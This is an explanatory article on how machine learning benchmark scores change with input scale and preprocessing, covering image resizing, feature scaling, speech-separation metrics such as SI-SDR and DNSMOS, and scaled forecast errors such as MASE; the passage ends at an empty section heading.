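# Benchmark scores that depend on input scale and preprocessing

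## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, such as photographs, recordings or rows of a table, together with a metric, which is a rule that turns a system's answers on those items into a number. Researchers use these scores to rank systems and track progress. A score can change when an evaluator changes the preprocessing or the input scale, even if the system stays the same, although readers usually treat the score as a property of the system. Preprocessing here means every step that changes the data before the model or the metric receives them, such as resizing an image, normalising the columns of a table, changing the volume of a recording or compressing a file. Input scale is the numerical size or resolution at which the data arrive, such as the unit of measurement, the amplitude of a signal or the number of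 pixels in an image.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) applied models trained on hospital ultrasound scans to images from a cheap handheld probe. Resizing every image directly to the model's input size gave a mean absolute error of 49.45 mm. Letterboxing, which keeps the image's proportions and fills the rest of the frame with a border, gave 16.59 mm with the same images and trained models. Squeezing a head along one axis makes the fitted ellipse too small, and with direct resizing the measurement was too short in every case. Results also varied far more across the five trained models under direct resizing (a standard deviation of 12.03 mm, against 0.57 mm). The handheld probe was still a real difficulty, since even the best pipeline left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices, but direct resizing made that gap look about three times as large.

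### From stored data to a number

A stored file goes through preprocessing, the model and post-processing before the metric produces a score. *The Design and Implementation of a Scalable DL Benchmarking Platform* (2019) describes these steps for image classification. Software decodes each file into an array of numbers, arranged by height, width and colour channel, then resizes and normalises the array. The model turns the array into one number per class. Post-processing sorts those numbers to find the most likely labels, and the metric compares them with the correct label.

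The results of these steps depend on the software used. *SysNoise* (2023) found that common libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster version of the mathematical transform involved. Resizing has to estimate pixel values at positions where the original has none, and the study tried eleven ways of doing so from two packages. Such mismatches between training and deployment, together with later ones such as lower numerical precision, cut scores by up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection.

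A language model's score also depends on its prompt, its tools and its scaffold, the software that operates it as an agent. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Removing the model o4-mini's access to tools lowered its score on one engineering benchmark from 74% to 38%. The research group Epoch AI reports differences of up to 15% on a popular coding benchmark from switching the scaffold. A new prompt or a missing tool plainly alters what the model has to work with, but a change of input scale seems less likely to matter because the photographs, the questions and the software can all stay the same.

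### Invariance and equivariance

Let T_c be a transformation that rescales the data by a factor c, for example by multiplying every sample of a recording by c. A function f is invariant to T_c if f(T_c(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every c. It is equivariant if f(T_c(x)) = T′_c(f(x)), where T′_c is the corresponding change to the output. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) notes that invariance is the special case where T′_c leaves the output unchanged. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) illustrates equivariance with an object detector, which draws a box around each object. If an object moves five pixels to the right, an equivariant detector's box moves by the same amount in the same direction.

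Formal definitions, such as the one in *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024), require the transformations to form a group. This means, among other things, that each transformation must have an inverse that undoes it. Multiplying by a positive number c meets this requirement because multiplying by 1/c undoes it. Shrinking a photograph does not, because the lost detail can't be recovered.

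We can now write the score as S(model, T_c(data)). S is constant in c if an evaluator would have reported the same number at every scale in the range considered. Whether it is constant depends on the combination of model and metric. For example, if an image and its correct box are doubled in width and height, a detector that is equivariant to enlargement doubles its predicted box too. If the metric is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, both areas grow fourfold and the score does not change. If the metric is the distance in pixels between the centres of the boxes, the error doubles, even though the detector scaled its prediction correctly.

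A model's score can stay the same across image resolutions even when its answers change. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at several resolutions. They point out that gains on questions a model first got wrong can offset losses on questions it first got right, so neither shows in overall accuracy. They argue that using one resolution per image, as standard benchmarks do, amounts to assuming that image scale doesn't affect performance.

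### Where scale enters

Scale can affect a benchmark score through the metric, the data, or the model's input handling. In speech separation, where a system pulls overlapping voices apart, some metrics compare the output with a reference recording sample by sample, so a perfectly separated voice at half the volume loses points. The scale of the data can also contain information about the answer. In many simulated datasets for causal discovery (working out which variables influence which), variance tends to grow from causes to effects, so sorting the variables by variance recovers much of the causal order. A vision-language model may shrink an image that exceeds its size limit, losing small details before the network processes them.

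The two problems need different fixes. A metric that ignores volume solves the speech problem, but a similar change wouldn't help with the simulated data, where the answers may be correct and only the way they were reached is suspect.

Preprocessing can hide an effect as well as cause one. If it turns an image and its altered copy into the same array, the model receives identical input, and the constant score reflects only the preprocessing. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found a version of this with blur and noise. Three of the models it tested, LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, resize every image to 336 or 224 pixels. Blurring the full-size images left the "vision-win rate", the share of cases in which the image prevails in the model's answer, nearly flat. Applying the same levels of blur and noise after resizing lowered the rate to between 0.34 and 0.37 at the strongest blur. The items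 and the code were the same in both runs. A flat curve on full-size images is therefore poor evidence that the network itself is robust.

### Lossless and lossy transformations

Changing metres to centimetres loses no information, since dividing by 100 restores the original. Changing the volume of a recording is also reversible until some sample exceeds the largest value the file format can hold. The format then clips those samples to its limit, and turning the volume down again does not restore them. Any amount of downsampling, which reduces the number of pixels in an image, loses information because many different originals produce the same smaller image.

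Lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards image detail to save space, often without visible effect. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared four JPEG quality settings while holding the prompts and data splits fixed. On BLINK RD, a benchmark that marks points on the image, the ranking of models fluctuated considerably. On MME, a more general benchmark, only one swap occurred in the ranking of nine models. The effect of compression therefore depends on what visual information the task requires, and an evaluator cannot predict it from the compression setting alone.

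Normalisation is reversible if it divides all recordings by one known number. Dividing each recording by its own peak makes a loud and a quiet copy identical, so the difference in loudness is lost unless the evaluator keeps the divisors. That loss is fine for transcribing speech but ruinous for telling a whisper from a shout.

An evaluator can fairly expect a constant score only when preprocessing changes neither the correct answer nor the information available to the model. If downsampling makes a number plate illegible, the drop in score measures how much the task depended on the lost detail and is not in itself a defect in the model. Preprocessing can also change the correct answer. Measuring head circumference in millimetres from an ultrasound image requires a conversion factor, the number of millimetres per pixel. If software halves the image's width and height but leaves the factor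 unchanged, the circumference implied by the file is also halved, and a model that measures it correctly will report the smaller value.

### Rescaling at test time, or before training as well

The discussion so far has assumed a trained model, but many machine learning benchmarks also include training. An evaluator can then rescale either the test data alone or both the training and test data. Let A(D) denote the model that a training method A produces from data D. Rescaling only the test data gives S(A(D_train), T_c(D_test)), which tests the trained model. Rescaling both gives S(A(T_c(D_train)), T_c(D_test)), which tests the training method, because the method can adapt to the new scale during training.

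Rescaling a feature in only the test data can change a linear regression model's score, even when rescaling it in both the training and test data would not. Suppose the model predicts wx + b from a feature x. If x is multiplied by c in both sets, ordinary least squares finds the weight w/c, and the prediction (w/c)(cx) + b equals the original. If only the test values are multiplied by c, the model predicts wcx + b, which differs from the original prediction unless c is 1 or w is 0. Scikit-learn's *common pitfalls* guide reports a mean squared error of 62.80 for a linear model trained on a rescaled feature and tested on the raw one. With the same rescaling applied to the test data, the error was 0.90.

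The numbers that define the rescaling, such as an average to subtract, must come from the training data alone. Otherwise information about the test items leaks into training and can inflate the score. scikit-learn gives an example using feature selection, a more drastic kind of preprocessing. On random data with two classes, choosing the 25 most promising of 10,000 features from the full dataset produced an accuracy of 0.76. Choosing them from the training data alone produced 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing.

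### Which learning methods depend on the units

Two kinds of rescaling are especially common. Standardisation subtracts a variable's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, so that z = (x − μ)/σ has mean 0 and variance 1. Min-max scaling computes (x − min)/(max − min), which puts the smallest value at 0 and the largest at 1. Both remove the unit of measurement, because changing the unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. De Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2022), in *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance*, warn that outliers distort both. For example, if heights run from 1.50 to 2.00 m and someone types 180 instead of 1.80, min-max scaling puts all the other heights between 0 and 0.003.

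The reason for rescaling inputs is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the closest training item. Suppose the query is a person who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 70 kg. The training set contains person A (1.79 m, 74 kg) and person B (1.60 m, 71 kg), who have different labels.

| Unit of height | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
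| Metres | √(0.01² + 4²) = 4.00 | √(0.20² + 1²) = 1.02 | B |
| Centimetres | √(1² + 4²) = 4.12 | √(20² + 1²) = 20.02 | A |

Converting height from metres to centimetres flips the prediction, although the people are the same and the conversion loses no information. In metres, the height differences are numerically so small that weight decides almost everything, whereas in centimetres a 20 cm gap outweighs a few kilograms. Only the relative scale of the features matters, since multiplying height and weight by the same number would stretch every distance equally and change no prediction. Converting only the query to centimetres gives distances of 178.25 and 178.40. Height then far outweighs weight, and the nearest neighbour is more or less whoever in the training set is tallest.

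Standardising both features would make the outcome independent of the units, but not necessarily right, because it amounts to deciding that one standard deviation of height should count as much as one of weight. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* gives an example where standardising helps, using a dataset of wines in which one chemical measurement has far larger values than the rest. The example first compresses the data into the two directions along which they vary most, then trains a classifier. Accuracy was 35.19% without standardisation and 96.30% with it. According to the same guide, scaling can hurt when the small-valued features are mostly noise, because it lets them contribute more.

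Decision trees are mostly unaffected by input scale. A tree splits items with tests of the form "is x greater than t?", and after any monotone (order-preserving) rescaling, a new threshold can separate the training items in the same way. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, found an exception for values absent from the training data. Many programs put the threshold halfway between the two training values on either side of a split. If those values are 2 and 10, the threshold is 6, and a new item with x = 7 falls on the upper side. If the feature is squared, the threshold becomes (4 + 100)/2 = 52, and the new item, now at 49, falls on the lower side. A change of units cannot cause this, because the midpoint moves in proportion to the values.

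Gradient descent adjusts each weight in small steps. For a linear predictor, the step is proportional to the feature's value, so a feature c times larger produces a step c times larger. The adjusted weight is then multiplied by the larger feature, so the step's effect on the prediction grows by c². Ross, Mineiro and Langford (2013), in *Normalized online learning*, give the example of house-price data, which may record land in acres or square feet. An acre is 43,560 square feet, so the choice of unit changes a step's effect by a factor of almost 1.9 billion, and no single learning rate suits both. Their simplest remedy tracks each feature's largest magnitude so far and divides the feature's update by the square of that magnitude, which cancels the c² factor.

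In *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) measured how rescaling the data before training and testing affects accuracy, across 16 datasets and 14 learning methods. One dataset covers 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties, with 16 numerical features for each bean.

| Method | Accuracy, unscaled | Accuracy, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (tree ensemble) | 0.9275 | 0.9263 |
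| Random forest (tree ensemble) | 0.9238 | 0.9226 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.7113 | 0.9216 |
| Support vector machine | 0.5803 | 0.9263 |
| Neural network | 0.2980 | 0.9327 |

Scaling the dry bean data moves the neural network from last place to first. Pinheiro and colleagues left every method at its default settings, and tuning might have improved some of the unscaled results, so the size of the jump depends partly on those defaults. The effect is also larger on dry beans than on some other datasets. On the small iris dataset, all five methods scored 100% without scaling.

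Published comparisons often don't report how the data were scaled. De Amorim and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited classification papers since 2018 that used a popular dataset repository, and only 16 mentioned scaling. They suspect that most of the other 34 scaled their data without saying so. In their experiments with 82 datasets and 20 classification methods, a badly chosen scaling technique could give worse results than no scaling.

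## How volume changes scores in speech separation

Speech separation software splits overlapping voices into separate recordings. Speech enhancement software removes background noise, and researchers score it in much the same way. Researchers usually make test recordings by adding clean recordings together, so they can compare the software's estimate with the correct answer, called the reference. Changing a recording's volume multiplies all its samples (the numbers that make it up) by the same number, called the gain.

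Let s be the reference and ŝ the estimate, and let ‖s‖² stand for the energy of s, the sum of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the estimate is

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖s‖² / ‖s − ŝ‖²),

in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the error has as much energy as the voice itself, and every further 10 dB divides the error's energy by ten. SNR is a ratio, so unlike metrics that carry the data's units it stays the same if an evaluator doubles the volume of both recordings. It does change if only the estimate gets louder.

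### Raising the score by turning the volume down

A perfect copy of the voice at half volume leaves an error of s/2, which has a quarter of the voice's energy, so the copy's SNR is only 6.0 dB. At double volume, the error is as large as the voice and the SNR is 0 dB, the same score as complete silence.

A wrong volume can raise the score too, as Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, showed with a simple example. Take a mixture x = s + n, where n is the other voice. Suppose that s and n have the same energy E and are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their samples add up to zero, which is roughly true of two unrelated voices. Software that does nothing and returns x makes an error with the energy of n, so its SNR is 0 dB. Now multiply the mixture by a gain μ. The error becomes

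s − μx = (1 − μ)s − μn,

and because s and n are orthogonal its energy is simply [(1 − μ)² + μ²]E. At μ = 1/2 the bracket equals 1/2, and the SNR is 10 log₁₀ 2, or about 3 dB. The listener hears the same two voices, only quieter.

Lowering the volume raises the score more on harder mixtures. If the other voice has ten times the energy of the target, the unprocessed mixture has an SNR of −10 dB. The best gain is then 1/11, which is close to silence, and it raises the SNR to 0.4 dB. Researchers often report the improvement over the unprocessed mixture, so changing the volume alone would count as a 10.4 dB improvement.

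Le Roux and colleagues warn that algorithms could exploit this loophole without being designed to. For a given reference, the estimate with the smallest squared error has the highest SNR, so training a network to minimise squared error favours a quiet output wherever the network cannot tell the voices apart.

### Letting the reference change volume

Their repair is to adjust the volume of the reference to suit the estimate. Choose the number α that brings αs as close as possible to ŝ. Minimising ‖αs − ŝ‖² gives

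α = ⟨ŝ, s⟩ / ‖s‖²,

where ⟨ŝ, s⟩ is the sum of the products of their samples. In geometric terms αs is the projection of the estimate onto the line through the reference, which is the part of the estimate that copies the voice at some volume. The remainder, ŝ − αs, is orthogonal to the voice. The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) compares the energies of these two parts:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖²).

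Multiplying ŝ by c also multiplies α by c, so the energies of the projection and the remainder both change by a factor of c², which cancels in their ratio. For the rescaled mixture μx, α equals μ because n is orthogonal to s. The projection is μs and the remainder is μn. These have equal energy, so SI-SDR stays at 0 dB at every volume, which seems right for software that has separated nothing.

*On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (Kolbæk, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for ignoring volume altogether. Many neural networks don't guarantee the level of their output, and volume has little effect on the quality or intelligibility of speech. Le Roux and colleagues add that an engineer may turn a whole recording down to avoid clipping, which shouldn't count as a separation error.

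For uses where the volume does matter, they offer a scale-dependent version:

SD-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αs‖² / ‖s − ŝ‖²) = SNR + 10 log₁₀ α².

The denominator is the full error again. By Pythagoras's theorem it splits into the remainder ‖ŝ − αs‖² and a rescaling error ‖s − αs‖², so the metric charges for both. For the rescaled mixture the ratio inside the logarithm is μ²/[(1 − μ)² + μ²], which peaks at μ = 1. Turning the mixture down now costs points. Turning it up costs much less, since the score never falls below −3 dB however loud the mixture becomes. Le Roux and colleagues suggest taking the lower of SNR and SD-SDR where errors in both directions matter. The formulas give the following scores, in dB:

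| Estimate | SNR | SI-SDR | SD-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture at half volume | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Mixture at double volume | −7.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Perfect voice at half volume | 6.0 | unlimited | 0 |
| Perfect voice at double volume | 0 | unlimited | 6.0 |

### A toolkit that ignored too much

When Le Roux and colleagues wrote, hundreds of papers had relied on a toolkit named BSS_eval, whose signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) has the opposite fault from SNR. The toolkit's most widely used function filters the reference before comparing it with the estimate. The filter has 512 taps, so it replaces each sample with a weighted sum of 512 samples. The weights determine how strongly each frequency comes through, and the toolkit computes the weights that bring the reference closest to the estimate.

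The reference is filtered before scoring because it may be the voice as it left the speaker's mouth, while the microphone recorded that voice with the echoes of a room. A short filter can imitate those echoes, but with 512 free weights it can also imitate many other changes. If separation software destroys some frequencies, the fitted filter removes roughly the same frequencies from the reference, and the score doesn't reflect the damage. The filter also depends on each system's estimate, so two competing systems are scored against different references.

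Le Roux and colleagues trained a filter to damage a recording of a man speaking by lowering its SI-SDR as far as possible. The filter let through only a couple of narrow frequency bands. SI-SDR fell to −4.7 dB, but the BSS_eval score was still 11.6 dB. They designed this case to make BSS_eval fail and used a single utterance, so it is weak evidence about ordinary systems.

Two cruder tests suggest that the fault can appear even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The first added faint white noise to speech and deleted more and more of its frequencies. SNR, SI-SDR and SD-SDR fell steadily, but the toolkit's score stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost nothing remained, and it rose at one point, when 40% of the frequencies were gone. The second test put noise as strong as the speech into one frequency band and varied how much of that band to keep. SNR and SI-SDR both peaked at the best compromise,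 which is to keep about half the amplitude, but the toolkit's score kept rising until the band was silent.

An older release of BSS_eval, version 2.1, included a better option, a function that allows only the reference's volume to change. Its SDR is the same as SI-SDR. The toolkit's website gave advice on which version to use, but most papers on single-microphone separation used version 3.0, with its long filter. The function recommended in version 4 leaves the reference unchanged, so its SDR is plain SNR, and changing the volume of a system's output can again raise its score.

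### Half a decibel

BSS_eval and SI-SDR differ far less on working systems than on the damaged recording. Le Roux and colleagues collected published results on wsj0-2mix, the standard benchmark of two overlapping voices. In every result, the BSS_eval improvement was 0.3 to 0.6 dB higher than the SI-SDR improvement.

| Method | SI-SDR improvement (dB) | BSS_eval SDR improvement (dB) |
|---|---|---|
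| TasNet | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Deep attractor networks | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Chimera++ | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| WA-MISI-5 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Conv-TasNet | 14.6 | 15.0 |

Papers had often treated a gain of around 0.1 dB as proof that one method was better than another. A gap of half a decibel can distort such comparisons because it varies between systems by up to 0.3 dB, three times the claimed gain. Le Roux and colleagues say the problem casts doubt on some of their own earlier results.

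Still, among the systems for which Le Roux and colleagues give both SDR and SI-SDR, no two change places between the measures. This includes idealised methods that use the true voices. The closest case is two idealised methods that are 0.1 dB apart on SI-SDR and tied on SDR. So the large advances of those years were real, and only the small ones are in doubt. All of these systems produced speech of good quality, and Le Roux and colleagues expect the measures to disagree more where the output is worse.

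A more ordinary risk is that someone compares one system's SDR with another's SI-SDR. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (Jepsen, Christensen and Jensen, 2025) lists SI-SDR improvements for 20 models on the same benchmark. It gives 10.0 dB for permutation invariant training, an early method. Le Roux and colleagues list the same 10.0 dB as a BSS_eval SDR and give no SI-SDR for that method.

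### Predicted listener ratings

SI-SDR requires a clean reference, which recordings of real conversations lack because a microphone meant for one speaker also picks up the others. Listeners can rate the output instead, usually on a five-point scale, and the average of their ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers use neural networks that predict the ratings from the recording alone. A popular one, DNSMOS, predicts three scores: speech quality (SIG), how unobtrusive the background is (BAK), and overall quality (OVRL).

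The volume problem returned with these predictors. In CHiME-7 UDASE, a 2023 competition, teams cleaned up recordings of real dinner parties. The organisers' 2024 paper, *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues), reports that SI-SDR and two older reference-based metrics don't depend on the volume of the estimate, whereas DNSMOS and another predictor, NORESQA-MOS, are "very sensitive" to it. The earlier task description, *The CHiME-7 UDASE task* (2023), singles out SIG and BAK for this sensitivity.

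The organisers therefore set every output to the same loudness, −30 LUFS, before computing any score. LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale) is a decibel-like scale that weights frequencies according to human hearing. Its zero is based on the highest level a digital file can hold, so ordinary recordings have negative values. *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* (2024) explains that a gain of 6 dB raises the loudness by 6 units, and that the standard measurement leaves out very quiet passages so that pauses don't lower the average.

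*Improved Normalizing Flow-Based Speech Enhancement using an All-pole Gammatone Filterbank* (2022) found that for one test item the outputs of different systems ranged from −17 to −24 LUFS, more than a factor of two in amplitude, although the noisy input and the clean speech were both at −22.8. An output that matched the clean speech perfectly except for being at −17 LUFS would score only 0.4 dB on plain SNR.

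SI-SDR may have contributed to this spread. It is the same at every volume, so training a network to maximise it doesn't teach the network to get the volume right. The baseline systems for CHiME-7 UDASE were trained this way. Removing one metric's dependence on volume can therefore leave output levels uncontrolled, and other metrics may depend on those levels.

One plausible reason DNSMOS responds to volume is the format of its input. According to *DNSMOS P.835* (2021), the network receives a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment, in decibels. A 6 dB gain adds 6 to every value in the grid. Unless another step removes that constant, the network has to learn from its training examples to ignore it, and it would not learn this from examples at similar levels.

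Sensitivity to volume is not necessarily a mistake. People do mark a recording down for being too quiet, and SIGMOS, another predictor, has a separate score for loudness. The sensitivity becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to measure how well the software removed noise, but the score partly reflects a volume setting.

It is unclear how much DNSMOS scores change per decibel. Leglaive and colleagues describe the sensitivity only in words, and no one seems to have published a curve of score against gain. Without one, there is no way to correct older DNSMOS comparisons that didn't fix the level, or to tell which of them are affected.

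The choice of −30 LUFS is a convention, and the 2022 study used −23 LUFS for its listening test. If a predictor depends on level, its scores at the two settings are not comparable, and systems might rank differently. Recordings normalised to the same loudness can also contain speech at different levels. When speech and noise are equally strong, the noise accounts for half the energy, so after normalisation the speech is about 3 dB quieter than in a clean recording.

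### What remains after fixing the volume

The CHiME-7 UDASE results also show the limits of normalisation. Leglaive and colleagues scored two extreme "estimates" alongside the real systems, using synthetic mixtures for which they had the clean speech. One estimate was white noise, a steady hiss with no speech in it, and the other was the clean speech.

| Output, all at −30 LUFS | SI-SDR (dB) | DNSMOS SIG | DNSMOS OVRL |
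|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | −54.8 | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| Unprocessed mixture | 6.6 | 3.50 | 2.85 |
| N&B | 13.0 | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| CMGAN-FT | 4.7 | 3.96 | 3.53 |
| Clean speech | 43.6 | 3.41 | 2.91 |

A hiss scores 2.86 out of 5 for speech quality, and clean speech scores lower than the noisy mixture. CMGAN-FT, which was trained using DNSMOS scores as a target, scores much higher than the clean speech. N&B, which came first in the listening test, scores well below CMGAN-FT. The clean speech may have scored modestly because some of the recordings are mediocre, having been made by volunteers. Every output had the same loudness, so volume can't explain the pattern.

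Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, measured how often predictors and listeners agree on which of two systems is better, counting a difference of up to 0.125 points as a tie. On the CHiME-7 UDASE listening data, DNSMOS matched the listeners' judgments in 30.8% of comparisons, about the same as choosing at random among win, loss and tie. The best of the six predictors reached 65.7%. These percentages are rough because the data cover only five conditions, which give ten pairs. On a much larger set, 23 systems from the URGENT 2024 competition, DNSMOS reached 52.9% and the best predictor 76.8%.

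The URGENT 2024 organisers ranked entries on a combination of 13 metrics. In *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025) report that two teams scored very well on the quality predictors DNSMOS and NISQA but badly on almost every other metric. One of these teams had the highest DNSMOS score in the challenge, but its SDR of 0.41 dB was lower than that of the unprocessed recordings, and listeners ranked it 18th of 23.

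REAL-TSE, a 2026 competition to extract one chosen person's voice from real conversations, had trouble with DNSMOS as well. Near the end, the organisers noticed that some entries had very high OVRL scores that didn't match what they heard. *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to over-optimisation, meaning that teams had trained, post-processed or selected their outputs in ways that raised this particular score. The paper does not attribute the scores to volume, but it also describes no loudness normalisation before scoring, so the results are not evidence for or against an effect of volume.

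Their remedy was to rank entries on P808, an older version of DNSMOS that teams did not seem to have targeted. On the offline track, its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.466, compared with 0.182 for OVRL. That is still weak, and P808 would presumably become a target too if later competitions announced it in advance. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping one ranking metric hidden or having people check it.

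Setting a common loudness is worth doing because it takes almost no effort and removes one known source of error, but it can't turn a poor predictor into a good one.

### Tasks where volume matters

A metric that ignores volume is the wrong choice when the system is supposed to control volume. In a meeting, someone near the microphone may be far louder than someone at the end of the table. *SE-AGCNet* (2026) describes a system that removes noise and evens out loudness together, aiming for −23 LUFS. SI-SDR would give the same score to an output at that level and to the same output played 20 dB quieter. The study therefore measures loudness directly, partly by averaging over three-second windows so that near and distant speakers count equally. It also uses the loudness score from SIGMOS.

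SI-SDR is invariant only to a gain that stays constant throughout the recording. Suppose software extracts a voice perfectly but halves the volume midway, and the two halves of the original have equal energy. The best α is then 0.75, which fits neither half, and the score drops from infinity to 9.5 dB. A system that correctly raises the volume of quiet speakers in a meeting would lose points in the same way if the reference kept the original levels.

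### Noisy references

SI-SDR also assumes that the reference is clean. Jepsen and colleagues worked out what happens when it isn't. Let the reference be s = v + n, where v is the true voice and n is some background noise from the original recording session, uncorrelated with v. Suppose the software is perfect and returns exactly v. Write V and N for the two energies. Then α = V/(V + N), the projection has energy V²/(V + N), and the remainder has energy VN/(V + N). Their ratio is V/N, so

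SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(V/N),

which is the signal-to-noise ratio of the reference itself. If the noise in the reference is 20 dB below the voice, perfect software scores 20 dB. Software that also reproduces the noise scores higher.

A ceiling of 20 dB would have had little effect on the scores of 2018 systems, which achieved improvements of 10 to 15 dB. The best model in Jepsen and colleagues' list achieves 24.2 dB, and 14 of the 20 models listed used SI-SDR as their training objective as well as their score. With improvements that large, part of the difference between two models may be how accurately they reproduce hiss.

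It is hard to measure how noisy the references are because nobody has a cleaner copy to compare them with. Jepsen and colleagues heard noise in the wsj0-2mix references, and noise-removal software raised the references' predicted quality. Zhang and colleagues report a similar problem in the URGENT 2024 training data, which come partly from the same Wall Street Journal recordings. An automatic estimate put about 2,000 supposedly clean items below 0 dB, and a manual check found that most of them were noisy.

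Jepsen and colleagues then trained three copies of one separation model, one on the original references, one on denoised references, and one on denoised references with extra noise in the mixtures. NISQA rated the output of the two models trained on denoised references as less noisy but more distorted, with no gain in overall quality. The distortion probably came from the denoising software. Across the three models, less predicted noise was associated with a lower SI-SDR, as the derivation implies. The derivation is stronger evidence than this result, because NISQA's predictions matched listeners' preferences in only 67.1% of the URGENT 2024 comparisons made by Kusunoki and colleagues.

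## Forecast errors measured in the units of the data

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales. A forecasting model takes the past values and predicts the next few. Let y be a true value and ŷ its forecast. The two most common error measures are the mean squared error (MSE), which averages (y − ŷ)², and the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages |y − ŷ|.

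Multiplying a series and its forecast by a positive number c changes each error from y − ŷ to c(y − ŷ), which multiplies the MAE by c and the MSE by c². A sales forecast in cents therefore has 10,000 times the MSE of the same forecast in euros. On a single series, this does not change how models compare, because every model's error is multiplied by the same factor. In an average over several series, however, the series with the largest numbers can determine the result.

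Suppose a benchmark consists of series A, with a standard deviation of 100, and series B, with a standard deviation of 1. Each model misses by the same amount at every step.

| | Error on A | Error on B | MSE, raw | MSE after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 50.1 | 0.130 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 60.5 | 0.011 |

Model 1 scores better on raw errors because it is one unit closer on series A, which typically varies by 100. Model 2 is five times more accurate on series B, but this lowers its raw average error by only 0.12. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of its series reverses the order, and so would recording series A in a unit 100 times larger. The order also reverses under MAE, where Model 1 has the lower raw error (5.25 against 5.55) and Model 2 has the lower scaled error (0.105 against 0.30).

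The raw ranking makes sense if both series are in euros and every euro of error matters equally. Most benchmarks mix unrelated units, though, so the weight each series gets depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Choosing the divisor

Dividing the errors on a series by some number weights that series, so each remedy is a choice of weights. The simplest remedy is to measure errors on standardised data, as *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) does for its MAE. This treats an error of one standard deviation as equally serious on every series, which is a poor assumption if a series has a trend. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. A forecast that repeats the latest value misses by 1 each time, or about 0.03 standard deviations, so it looks excellent even though it ignores the trend.

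The other common remedy is to compare the forecast with a naive one. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so its prediction for this December is last December's figure. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = (average of |y_t − ŷ_t| over the forecast period) / (average of |y_t − y_{t−m}| over the past),

where m is the number of steps in a season, such as 12 for monthly data. Both averages carry the unit, so it cancels, much as the volume cancels in SI-SDR. With m = 1, the forecast that repeats the latest value now scores 1 on the rising series. MASE assumes that the naive method's past errors show how hard a series is to predict.

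This assumption fails if the past hardly varies, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), one near-constant series among 47 electricity series raised the mean MASE of two neural models to around a million, although their typical performance on the group was unremarkable. The study excluded that series and based its main comparison on ranks.

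Short histories make the denominator unreliable too. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated series with a 12-step season and only 24 observations, which leaves 12 seasonal differences to average. In one scenario the standard deviation of the denominator across simulated series was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for series of 200 observations.

Studies also differ in which data they use to compute the denominator. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses the history before the forecast. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) uses the average one-step change in the context, the recent values the model receives. Even good models then tend to score above 1, because the forecast may reach many steps ahead while the denominator measures change over only one step. *TSFM Meets LLM* and *It's TIME* (2026) compute the denominator from the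 forecast period itself.

Suppose a series used to change by 2 units per step but changes by 8 during the forecast period, and a model's average error is 4. The model's MASE is 2 if the error is divided by the historical change and 0.5 if it is divided by the later one. All models share the denominator, so this choice does not affect which model scores best on that series, but it changes how much the series counts in an average and makes MASE values from different papers hard to compare.

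When the denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is computed from historical data, even the seasonal naive forecast rarely scores exactly 1. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) explains that this forecast's MASE is its average absolute error on new data divided by its average absolute error on old data.

### How current benchmarks combine the errors

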